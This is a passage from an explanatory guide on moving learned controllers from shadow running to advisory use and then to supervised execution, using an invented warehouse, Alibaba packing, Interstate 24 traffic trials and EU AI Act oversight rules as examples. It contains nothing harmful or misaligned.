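The formula needs an old policy that sometimes varies its choices. Suppose the invented warehouse's old software spends a week choosing at random, taking the oldest job 80% of the time and the closest of the 40 oldest jobs 20% of the time. The new policy would take the closest job 90% of the time. Ten logged trips look like this:

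| Job taken | Trips | Average minutes | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 8 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Closest | 2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The logged average is 6.0 minutes. The estimate for the new policy is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.125 \times 6.2 + 2 \times 4.5 \times 5.2}{10} = 5.3 \text{ minutes}$$

Two trips supply nine-tenths of the weight, so the estimate is sensitive to chance. If the ten trips had included only one closest-job trip, with the same averages, the estimate would be 3.0 minutes. With three, it would be 7.6. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by ten gives 5.4 and 5.3 minutes respectively, which is much steadier but adds a small bias.

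The calculation so far treats each trip separately. The main concern, though, is that taking closer jobs causes crowding or leaves old jobs waiting, and these effects appear only over many decisions. The warehouse makes ten assignments a minute. A logged minute in which all ten were closest jobs gets a weight of 4.5^10, or about 3.4 million, and the old software produces such a minute about once in ten million. By a standard rule of thumb for weighted samples, the operator would need about 1.2 million logged minutes, or 2.8 years of picking, to learn as much as from one minute of running the new policy.

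*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) calls this problem the "curse of horizon". *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point reduces the variance under certain conditions, but not always. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids the long product by comparing how often each policy would meet a given situation and take a given action in it, but the engineers then have to estimate those frequencies for a policy that has never run.

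Reweighting can't help if the old policy never tried the action. The warehouse's software normally takes the oldest job every time, so its ordinary logs contain no closest-job trips to reweight. The basic formula would then give the new policy an average trip of 0.62 minutes, which is obviously wrong. The steadier version would give 6.2 minutes, which looks plausible but is just the old software's average.

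Logs of human decisions are more varied, but a dispatcher doesn't record the probability of each choice, so engineers have to estimate it from her past behaviour. If she sends robots the long way round whenever she sees a spill, and the log doesn't mention spills, long routes will look slower than they are. The evaluation will then favour a policy that sends robots straight through.

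## The advisory stage, in which people carry out the recommendations

Shadow running, however long, can't show what happens when someone acts on the controller's proposals. The advisory stage can, but only for decisions slow enough for a person to review, so the operator of the invented warehouse starts with a slower decision than the six-second robot assignments. Every quarter of an hour, a dispatcher divides the 60 robots between the northern stations (1 to 4) and the southern stations (5 to 8). A separate policy recommends a split each time, making 80 recommendations in a 20-hour picking day. The operator will learn little from the results about the six-second assignments.

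### Who gets the advice, and what they do with it

The advice should go to the person who already makes the decision and is responsible for the results across the whole site. A team leader whose targets cover only the northern stations has a good reason to refuse to lend robots to the southern ones, even when the advice is good. Amazon seems to have had this problem when it piloted software that recommends where warehouse staff should work. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, reports that managers distrusted the advice most when following it could leave their own area short of people.

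Each recommendation needs a deadline. In the invented warehouse, the advice for 14:15 appears at 14:10 and disappears at 14:15, because a dispatcher who accepted it ten minutes late would be acting on queues that had already changed. If the dispatcher doesn't answer, the robots stay where they are. Counting silence as acceptance would move the site to supervised execution without anyone having decided to do so.

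The screen should show the proposed change, the expected result with and without it, the main measurements behind it and how old those measurements are. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested a detailed display with 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. When the process drifted from normal, software based partly on reinforcement learning showed one group what had gone wrong, which procedure to follow and what values to set. The other group worked without it. The researchers report that the support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. However, people can feel less burdened and still follow bad advice, and mistakes in a simulator have no real consequences.

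The dispatcher should also be able to change a recommendation, for example by moving three robots instead of four. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output. If she changes or refuses a recommendation, she picks a reason from a short list:

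| Reason | Example from the invented warehouse | What the engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| She knows something the controller doesn't | A picker at station 2 has gone home ill | Add a signal, or let her enter the absence |
| The advice is too much work | It moves one robot north and another south every 15 minutes | Penalise small changes in the reward |
| She has different priorities | She wants to protect a lorry that the reward treats like any other | Settle the priority with managers and change the specification |
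| She doubts the advice but can't say why | Eight robots seems too many | Replay both choices in the digital twin and show her the results |

Three of these reasons resemble those given in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) for why people depart from advice: they interpret the situation differently, they have different aims or restrictions, or they trust their own judgement or dislike algorithms. Effort matters too, and operators of Google's data-centre cooling complained that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out.

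Refusing a recommendation has to be easy and free of blame, or people will refuse in ways the log can't record. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, an internal Amazon document acknowledged that some sites had overstaffed areas, edited time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes in the system. Amazon replied that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent and came from an early pilot. An operator can guard against this by comparing the log with what happened on the floor. If the dispatcher accepted a move of four robots and only one crossed the building, the log's adherence figure is too high.

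### Measuring adherence where it matters

Much of a controller's advice will match what people would have done without it. If the invented dispatcher follows 68 of the day's 80 recommendations, her adherence is 85%. But if 60 of the 80 matched her own plan and she followed only eight of the other 20, her adherence is 40% where the advice could have made a difference.

Calculating the second figure requires knowing what the person receiving the recommendations had planned to do. On a random quarter of decisions, the software could ask her to enter her choice before it shows the recommendation. That would reveal about five disagreements a day, or 100 in 20 days. Asking every time would take longer, and people who have just committed to a plan may be less willing to change it. The site's old rule could also stand in for her plan, but then any habits she has that differ from the rule would look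 like responses to the advice.

### When the best plan is the wrong advice

Training normally assumes that the site will carry out every action the policy chooses. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a policy that is best under this assumption can be the wrong one to recommend. In their model, a person follows the advice with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they usually do:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

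Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the person's usual practice, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the mixture that the site actually gets.

In the invented warehouse, a large lorry is due to leave from the north side at 14:30. The dispatcher usually lends the north two robots and leaves them there, which gets four more containers out on time. The controller's better plan is to lend eight robots at 14:00 and return them at 14:15, for a gain of ten containers. But if the dispatcher leaves all eight in the north, as she normally would, the southern stations fall behind and the site loses 20 containers.

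Once the eight robots have gone north, the plan is worth more than the safe one only if

$$10\theta - 20(1-\theta) > 4$$

which means that $\theta$ must exceed 0.8. The dispatcher may also refuse the first step and use her safe plan instead. Taking both steps into account, the expected gain from recommending the two-step plan is

$$\theta(30\theta - 20) + 4(1-\theta)$$

| Probability of following each step | Expected gain from recommending the two-step plan | Gain from the safe plan |
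|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 4 |

At adherence rates between 0 and 0.8, the site would do better with no advice. A manager who persuades the dispatcher to follow 40% of the advice instead of 20% makes the result worse, because she starts more plans that she doesn't finish. This leaves her in a situation that her usual practice never creates and handles badly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a similar example. In one version, recommending the optimal plan does worse than current practice unless people follow it more than 95% of the time. They also prove that for any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems with arbitrarily large losses.

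The remedy is to account for refusals when choosing the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do this by replacing the effect of each action with a weighted mixture of its effect and that of usual practice, then solving the new problem in the ordinary way. In a digital twin, engineers could get much the same result by having a simulated dispatcher follow the policy's choice with probability $\theta$ and make her usual choice otherwise. The Interstate 24 simulator similarly modeled low compliance among drivers.

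If the estimates of $\theta$ and of usual practice are accurate, the advice never does worse on average than usual practice, because the policy can always recommend usual practice. Its average performance also improves, or at least doesn't fall, as adherence rises. The best advice changes only at certain thresholds, such as 0.8 in the invented example, so the operator needs a lot of data when an estimate is near one. If the dispatcher has followed 16 of 20 second steps, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the operator should keep to the safe plan for now.

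How much partial adherence matters depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested a standard problem about when to repair a deteriorating machine. If a person never repairs it unless told to, advice that assumes full adherence remains best as long as actual adherence is at least 88%. Below that, its return is up to 13.34% lower than that of the best advice for the actual adherence. If the person already repairs the machine once it breaks, the largest loss is 4.01%.

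Average adherence can still mislead, because the random refusals in the model are independent from one period to the next. Suppose half of the invented warehouse's dispatchers follow every recommendation and half follow none. Average adherence is 50%, and the formula gives a loss of 0.5 containers at that rate. In fact, half the plans gain ten containers and half gain four, an average of seven. The operator needs to know how often a dispatcher who took the first step also takes the second. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open whether their method is still optimal when random refusals persist over time.

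If people are equally likely to refuse any recommendation, and their decisions are unrelated and have immediate results, refusals reduce the benefit of good advice but don't change which advice is best. In a large experiment at Alibaba's warehouses, packers were advised which box to use for each parcel. These decisions also seem unrelated, with immediate results, but changing the advice to allow for refusals helped because packers were more likely to refuse some boxes than others, and each refusal took extra time.

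### The packers who chose a bigger box

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied software that specifies which items packers should put in which box, and in what order. The software used a conventional optimisation algorithm designed to fill boxes efficiently, not a reinforcement-learning controller. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages.

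The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure from the recommendations. In an information deviation, the packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that the software didn't account for whether items could fold or compress, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instruction exactly. For example, the items may fit the recommended box only in one awkward arrangement, so the packer gives up and fetches a larger one.

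The new version worked as follows:

1. A machine-learning model predicted which packages were likely to make a packer switch to a larger box.
2. For those targeted packages, the software changed its instructions in advance. According to Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, it prescribed a larger box from the start.
3. For the rest, the instructions stayed the same.

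The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or the original one. For targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

Switching fell partly because of how it is defined. A packer who was always going to use the larger box counts as switching under the old instruction but not under the new one. Packing time is better evidence because it falls only if the work gets faster, perhaps because the packer no longer tries the small box first. The 4.5% applies only to the targeted packages, so the saving across the whole warehouse must have been smaller unless other packages sped up too. Larger boxes can also cost more, although Miller reports that the time saved outweighs this and that Alibaba's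 projected savings are more than $2.6 million a year.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the targeted packages as those with more than a 50% chance of refusal, but under the original algorithm packers switched to a larger box for fewer than a third of them. The model apparently identified difficult packages well but overestimated how often packers would switch.

An operator who copies this method should apply it only to complexity deviations. If packers refuse a box because they know the jumpers inside will compress, the software needs that information, and prescribing the box they usually choose would only hide that it is missing. If the advice were adjusted to avoid every refusal, people would always follow it, but the controller would add nothing to what they already do.

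Dave and colleagues offer a more general model, in which a person can do something other than accept or refuse advice, and their willingness to follow it changes with experience. The software estimates the person's state of mind from past responses and chooses its advice accordingly. The model assumes that the person never has more information than the software. Dave and colleagues expect this to be true in most applications, but the folded clothes at Alibaba and the absent picker in the invented warehouse are both exceptions.

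### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

The adherence figure combines over-reliance, which means following bad advice, and under-reliance, which means refusing good advice. The next table shows two dispatchers in the invented warehouse who each received 200 recommendations that differed from their own plans. For each dispatcher, a later review found that 150 recommendations were better than the dispatcher's plan and 50 were worse.

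| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 75 of 150 | 40 of 150 |
| Bad advice followed | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Adherence | 40% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 50% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 80% |

Dispatcher A is cautious but catches nearly all the bad advice. Dispatcher B follows bad advice more often than good, perhaps because the bad recommendations happen to look familiar. More training in how the controller works might help A use it more. B shouldn't be the only check on the controller.

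It is hard to tell which advice was good, because the log contains the result of only the choice that was carried out. Sometimes a later fact shows which choice was better, such as a station turning out to have no picker. Engineers can also replay both choices in the digital twin, as long as the difference in results is larger than the twin's usual error. When a dispatcher says she would be happy with either choice, the software can pick one at random, and engineers can fairly compare the average results over many such cases, although this covers only decisions she found close.

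Response times are another clue. If the dispatcher usually takes 40 seconds to check a move of eight robots and begins accepting such moves in two seconds, she has probably stopped checking. To test this safely, engineers can add recommendations with known faults to a training session on the digital twin and count how many she catches. The session should also include good recommendations that look strange, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by refusing everything unusual.

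Some refusals cost money. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides hurt for products in decline but helped for products with growing sales, for which the tool may have had too little history. Making the merchants follow every recommendation would have removed the helpful overrides too. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about a field experiment on restocking shops, describes managers who delayed recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended none.

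Under-reliance can also sustain itself. A dispatcher who refuses the eight-robot plan never sees it work, so she has no reason to change her mind. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical study in which even a rational decision-maker may overrule a machine indefinitely, because they only get evidence when they choose to act. A weekly review of refused recommendations would give the dispatcher some of the missing evidence. It should replay the refusals that hurt performance most and include the cases in which she was right.

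Amazon's internal documents, by contrast, favoured enforcing the recommendations. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* quotes one as claiming that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly true, because a plan that managers keep changing never gets a proper test. But enforcement also loses information. Some managers complained that the software took staff away after dips in package volume that reversed within minutes. Engineers can check that complaint without enforcing anything, by counting how often volume recovered soon after such a recommendation. Amazon told Business Insider that it was testing the software at only a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

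### One recommendation or several options

The software can present several actions instead of recommending one, as GridOptions does in the electricity control room. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that it searches for options that do well on several objectives and differ from one another, so the operator doesn't have to choose between near-identical plans. An operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and may be tempted to accept it if busy or dismiss it if sceptical.

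For the lorry in the invented warehouse, such a display might look like this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lend two robots and leave them | Gains 4 containers and needs no further action | Leaves some northern containers late |
| Lend eight and return them at 14:15 | Gains 10 containers | Loses 20 if nobody returns them |
| Lend none | Doesn't disturb the southern stations | Gains nothing |

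The dispatcher can see from the second row why the return matters, which the instruction "lend eight robots" does not explain. She may then be more likely to finish the plan, or to decide at the start that she will be too busy at 14:15 and choose the first option, either of which is better than leaving the plan half-finished.

Comparing options takes longer, however, so this approach suits decisions made over minutes or hours. It may also fail to prevent over-reliance if people choose whichever option is listed first. Engineers can measure this if the software varies the order and logs it. They can also count how often people choose an option that is worse than another on every measure shown, which partly makes up for the lack of a simple adherence figure. The claim that GridOptions reduces over-reliance and under-reliance is based on its design, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't give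 figures for either error.

Railway dispatchers make similar decisions. When a train runs late, they may have to choose which of two trains goes first at a junction, and the choice affects other trains further along the line. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention Deutsche Bahn's automatic dispatching assistant as an example of efforts to improve the quality and speed of rerouting decisions, but give no figure for its effect on delays. Interpreting such a figure would also require knowing how often dispatchers followed the assistant when they would otherwise have done something else.

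### Why advisory results don't predict autonomous ones

Results from the advisory stage depend on both the controller's recommendations and how people carry them out, so the controller could do much better or much worse on its own. With 40% adherence, the two-step plan loses an average of 0.8 containers, but it would gain ten if the controller carried out both steps itself. An operator who judged the plan by its advisory results would therefore reject a plan that works well under automatic control.

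The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose 100 recommendations in the invented warehouse differ from the dispatcher's usual practice. Following 95 of them would gain two containers each over that practice, and following the other five would lose 50 each because they send robots to a station that has closed without notice. The dispatcher follows 80 of the good ones and one of the bad ones, so the site gains 110 containers. Acting alone, the controller would have gained 190 containers from the good recommendations and lost 250 from the bad ones, a net loss of 60. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give an example in which a mixture of advice and usual practice beats either one alone. In their model, this can happen only if neither is already optimal.

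As in shadow running, many of the controller's decisions also start from a floor that it didn't arrange. Even at 85% adherence, the chance that the next 20 recommendations, covering five hours, are all accepted is only about 4% if refusals are independent. The log therefore contains little evidence of how the controller copes with the long-term effects of its own decisions. The dispatcher may also get worse at catching bad advice as she gets less practice at planning on her own.

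The operator should therefore study the cases in which people were right to refuse a recommendation. In the invented example, the dispatcher stopped four decisions that would have lost a total of 200 containers. All four were controller failures with the same cause, though they look like successes in the advisory results because the dispatcher stopped them. This matters because the controller will soon send its own commands. The engineers can add a signal for closed stations, replay the four cases, and check that the controller no longer needs the dispatcher to catch these errors.

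## Supervised execution, in which the controller acts and a person can stop it

Once the engineers have fixed the faults that the dispatcher caught, the operator can let the controller send its own commands. In the advisory stage, the robots stayed where they were if the dispatcher did nothing, but in supervised execution the result depends on which of three arrangements the operator chooses.

| | Approval | Veto | Monitoring with a stop control |
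|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Approves each command before it takes effect | Has a set time in which to cancel a command | Watches the operation and can switch the controller off |
| Decision speeds it suits | One every few minutes, or slower | One every few minutes, or slower, if a short wait costs little | Any speed, including several a minute |
| If nobody responds | The command doesn't take effect | The command takes effect when the time runs out | The controller carries on |
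| Example from the invented warehouse | Moving robots between north and south every quarter of an hour | Sending ten robots to charge before a quiet period, with five minutes to object | Giving each free robot its next job, every six seconds |

Requiring a person's approval before the controller acts is the most cautious arrangement only if doing nothing is safe. If a motorway sign needed approval to change from 70 to 30 mph and the operator had stepped away, the sign would still show 70 to drivers approaching a jam. The road agency could instead let the controller lower limits immediately and require approval only to raise them.

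If the supervisor leaves the desk, every command takes effect unseen and the controller is effectively autonomous. The software can guard against this by requiring approval whenever the supervisor hasn't touched the screen for a while. Allowing 20 seconds for a veto on each of the 600 hourly assignments would also keep robots idle for a total of 200 minutes every hour, equivalent to losing more than three robots. The controller could avoid this delay by choosing each job 20 seconds before the robot becomes free, but it would then be using older data.

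Automation should be easier to switch off than on. The University of Iowa's *ADS for Rural America Phase 1 Evaluation Report* (2024) describes an automated vehicle whose safety driver can engage the automation only with a physical button, but can disengage it with a button, the steering wheel or the brake, so a driver who brakes in response to danger also takes over. A warehouse supervisor overseeing sixty robots has no such reflex, and must realise that the robots are doing something wrong before stopping them.

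### How much one person can supervise

Approving all 600 of the hypothetical warehouse's hourly assignments at 15 seconds each would take 150 minutes of work every hour, which would require 2.5 people working without a pause. The robots would also stand still during the reviews, losing 150 robot-minutes an hour.

If the controller refers only 5% of its assignments to a person and carries out the rest, the person gets 30 an hour, which take 7.5 minutes in total. A manager might conclude that one supervisor could look after eight warehouses.

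But finding out why a station's count is blank takes longer than 15 seconds, which is only enough time to read a screen. If each check takes two minutes, as it did for disagreements in the shadow log, 30 referrals fill the hour. Referrals also arrive in bursts. A failed sensor feed could raise the share referred from 5% to 60%, and an hour's 360 referrals would then take 90 minutes to check, even at 15 seconds each. The operator needs a rule for this case, such as switching to the fallback controller when more than five referrals are waiting.

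The supervisor's workload also does not indicate how safe the system is. Suppose 60 of the day's 12,000 assignments are harmful, and the software refers 600 assignments to the supervisor, who spends two and a half hours reviewing them and rejects 80% of the harmful ones she sees. If the software picks the 600 at random, she sees about three harmful assignments and stops two or three. If a better rule refers 45 of the 60 harmful assignments, she stops 36 in the same two and a half hours.

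### Which 5% to refer

Engineers can choose which decisions to refer to a person by uncertainty, consequence or novelty. A decision is uncertain when the policy scores two actions almost equally, or when several separately trained policies disagree. The most consequential decisions are those that would do the most damage if they were wrong, and the most novel are those whose observations differ most from the training data.

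Each method misses failures that another would catch, as three cases from the invented warehouse illustrate.

| Bad decision | Uncertainty | Consequence | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a robot whose 83% charge appears as 0.83% | Missed, because holding is the only permitted action | Missed, because one 30-second hold costs little | Referred, because working robots almost never report so little charge |
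| Sending a seventh robot to a station whose picker has left | Missed, because the policy clearly prefers this job | Referred, if the rule covers long queues | Missed, because the numbers look ordinary |
| Choosing the slower of two similar jobs during an order surge | Referred, because the scores are close | Missed, because the delay is short | Missed, because training included surges |

Uncertainty is the easiest of the three to calculate and probably the weakest on its own. Two jobs often have similar scores because either would be fine, so many of these referrals waste the supervisor's time. The worst errors may occur when the policy's scores are far apart and wrong.

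Selecting decisions by consequence is the best starting point because it doesn't depend on the policy's own scores. However, someone has to list the damaging outcomes in advance, and small losses that recur hundreds of times a day stay below the threshold. Selecting by novelty helps catch faults that nobody listed, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a new customer's goods. The operator could refer every high-consequence decision, then fill the remaining review slots with the most novel ones.

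Somebody must also check decisions that the software didn't refer. If engineers review a random sample of 100 of these a day, they will find a harmful one about every two days under random referral, and about every eight days under the better rule. They can do this the next day, when the results are known, so it doesn't add to the supervisor's load during the shift.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

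The 80% figure assumed an attentive supervisor. Even under the better rule, only 45 of her 600 referrals are harmful, so she should agree with the controller about 12 times for every time she should refuse, and she can easily fall into accepting everything.

Monitoring with a stop control is harder still, because the person may have nothing to stop for weeks. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source of information that rarely changes. In the classic experiment, reported in Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. The double steps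 came many times an hour, whereas a serious fault in a warehouse may occur once a month.

Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes decisions faster or from more data than a person can, even an attentive person can't check each one in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In the invented warehouse, the supervisor would watch the queues rather than each assignment. If a blank count makes the controller send every free robot to station 5, and she takes three minutes to notice the growing queue, 30 robots will already have received the wrong job.

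Skill fades as well as attention, and some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they reported little practice. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. A warehouse supervisor's job consists almost entirely of similar tracking, planning and fault-finding.

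In a control-room experiment by Abbas and colleagues, 47 participants were asked to respond to faults in a formaldehyde simulation. AI support lowered their workload and improved their awareness, but since they were there to deal with faults, the results don't show whether someone would notice one after a quiet month. Abbas and colleagues also propose a system that would detect when an operator is overloaded or likely to fail, and then offer to take over the recovery. This could help, but the operator would have to decide carefully whether to accept the offer when least able to do so.

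### Drills, manual running and alarms

Scheduled periods of manual operation have some direct experimental support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while monitoring a third, automated one over three 30-minute sessions. Participants were poor at detecting automation failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes and afterwards caught significantly more failures than those who had only monitored it. The benefit appeared within one experiment, so it may not last through weeks of uneventful shifts.

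Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Nobody can assign ten robots a minute by hand, but the invented warehouse could run on its old dispatch software for 15 minutes in each of three shifts, while the supervisor divides the robots between north and south herself. The old software makes nine assignments a minute instead of ten, so the warehouse would lose about 45 of the day's 12,000 assignments. Each period would also test the old software as a fallback.

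Drills are the only way to practise handling rare failures often. If a serious fault occurs once a month and four supervisors share the shifts, each will see about three a year, while a weekly drill on the digital twin provides 52. Bainbridge objected that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Supervisors should therefore use drills to practise diagnosing symptoms that could have several causes, instead of rehearsing one response to each known fault. The pilots' results also support this approach.

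Alarms relieve people of watching for known problems. Bainbridge objected that somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator won't monitor it effectively if it has worked for a long time. Engineers can test alarms by feeding them false readings.

Too many alarms can be as bad as none. If station counts freeze, one message that names the failed feed is more useful than eight warnings about eight stations. Helping people interpret an alarm also seems worthwhile. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds were similar to those of new nuclear operators. The students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide when software helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Like Abbas and colleagues' own experiment, this one provides evidence about what people do once they know something is wrong.

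### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, 16 months before the learned speed limits went live, a different project tested learned controllers in cars on Interstate 24. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt to smooth stop-and-go waves, which form when small changes in drivers' speed grow as they pass back through dense traffic. A car that holds a steadier speed and leaves a larger gap can absorb part of a wave.

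Of the 100 cars, 97 used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to adjust their ordinary adaptive cruise control. It worked as follows:

1. A central computer combined commercial traffic data, about three minutes old, with reports from the test cars, and sent each car a target speed.
2. The policy received that target, the car's own speed, the current cruise-control settings, and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead. It didn't receive the distance to that vehicle.
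3. The policy chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds.
4. A small computer in the car entered these settings by electronically imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

The manufacturer's cruise control still drove the car and kept its distance from the car ahead. The policy could set a speed only between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the last second, so at 40 mph it could set anything from 25 to 45. The final setting also had to lie between 20 and 73 mph. At 10 mph, the first rule allowed at most 15, but the second required at least 20. The second rule took precedence, so the setting became 20, although the cruise control would still hold the car back behind slower traffic.

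The project hired more than 150 drivers, including students, security guards and delivery drivers. They steered and followed assigned routes and lanes. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that they switched the system on whenever they were in their assigned lane, just as they would with normal cruise control, and switched it off before leaving the motorway. If a driver engaged it elsewhere, the car used its standard cruise control. Drivers drove their routes repeatedly for two hours, or less if they wanted a break.

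The drivers monitored a controller they could stop, under better conditions than most supervisors will have. Each was responsible for one car and had to steer, which probably kept them more alert than watching a screen would.

Drivers also left the system off much of the time. The controllers were engaged 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with the automation and to more reliable delivery of traffic information. An operator would want to log those two causes separately, since the first calls for training and the second for better communications.

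The engagement rate also affects how much the test could achieve. Nice and colleagues estimate that test cars, whether or not their controllers were on, made up 2.0 to 2.7% of traffic across all lanes on 18 November. At the previous day's engagement rate, only about 1.6 to 2.1% of traffic would have been under active control.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) had found fuel savings of more than 15% with 4% of cars controlled, in simulations using recorded drives with many stop-and-go waves. The simulated controller was always engaged, set acceleration directly and received the distance to the car ahead, so the 15% isn't a forecast for the road test.

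### What the test showed about energy

The test showed that a large fleet could run learned controllers in real traffic with ordinary drivers supervising, but it didn't establish that the controllers saved fuel. The cars covered 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours over five days.

Lee and colleagues didn't expect so few cars to remove every wave, and their maps of the road show that waves remained. They leave open whether the cars improved fuel efficiency overall, but point to some encouraging episodes. On 16 November, a large patch of high fuel use coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all off. Earlier that morning, a wave shrank as two active cars went through it, grew as four inactive cars went through, and shrank again when several active cars arrived.

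These episodes are what one would expect if the controllers worked, but they are weak evidence because the researchers picked them out of a map afterwards, and waves also grow and shrink on their own. Drivers may also have tended to switch the system off in heavy stop-and-go traffic, in which case the waves would explain why the controllers were off, rather than the reverse. Comparing the two days doesn't resolve these problems, because traffic differs from day to day. Switching all the controllers off during randomly chosen periods would have given a fairer comparison.

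The figure for the surrounding traffic's fuel use is a model estimate based on vehicle movements recorded by roadside cameras, not a direct measurement. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, a paper from 2025, describes the models as simple fitted functions of speed, acceleration and gradient. Lee and colleagues report that the models' estimates came within 4% of a more detailed simulation on flat roads. Much of that error would cancel out in a comparison of similar traffic, but less would if the models misjudged the fuel used in braking and accelerating, which the controllers were meant to reduce.

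*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced speed oscillations during the same experiment. This supports the idea of smoothing waves, but the car's controller used a hand-designed formula, not a learned policy. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from the same road in 2024 to study how much smoothing could save. Because it studies potential savings in later traffic, it doesn't show what the 100 cars saved.

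### What European law asks of the supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
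- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The article doesn't require approval before each action, so all three arrangements could comply. It sets no response time and no maximum number of decisions per supervisor. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A stop button alone would be weak evidence of compliance if drills show that supervisors rarely notice when they need to press it.

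Whether these duties apply depends on what the controller is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A controller that lowers speed limits to prevent crashes could well qualify. One that only retimes traffic lights to shorten journeys is more likely to fall outside the list, provided separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights and a failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

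In employment, the list covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. The invented warehouse's controller isn't on the list because it gives jobs to robots. Software that sends the nearest free picker to a station probably isn't covered either. Software that gives the heaviest stations to whoever picked fastest that week probably is, in which case employers would have to tell workers and their representatives before using it. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

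The amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include road traffic and work. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, though machinery will get its AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation. An operator who starts supervised execution before the duties apply can use the time to measure how often and how quickly supervisors catch planted faults.

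## Deciding whether the evidence justifies more authority

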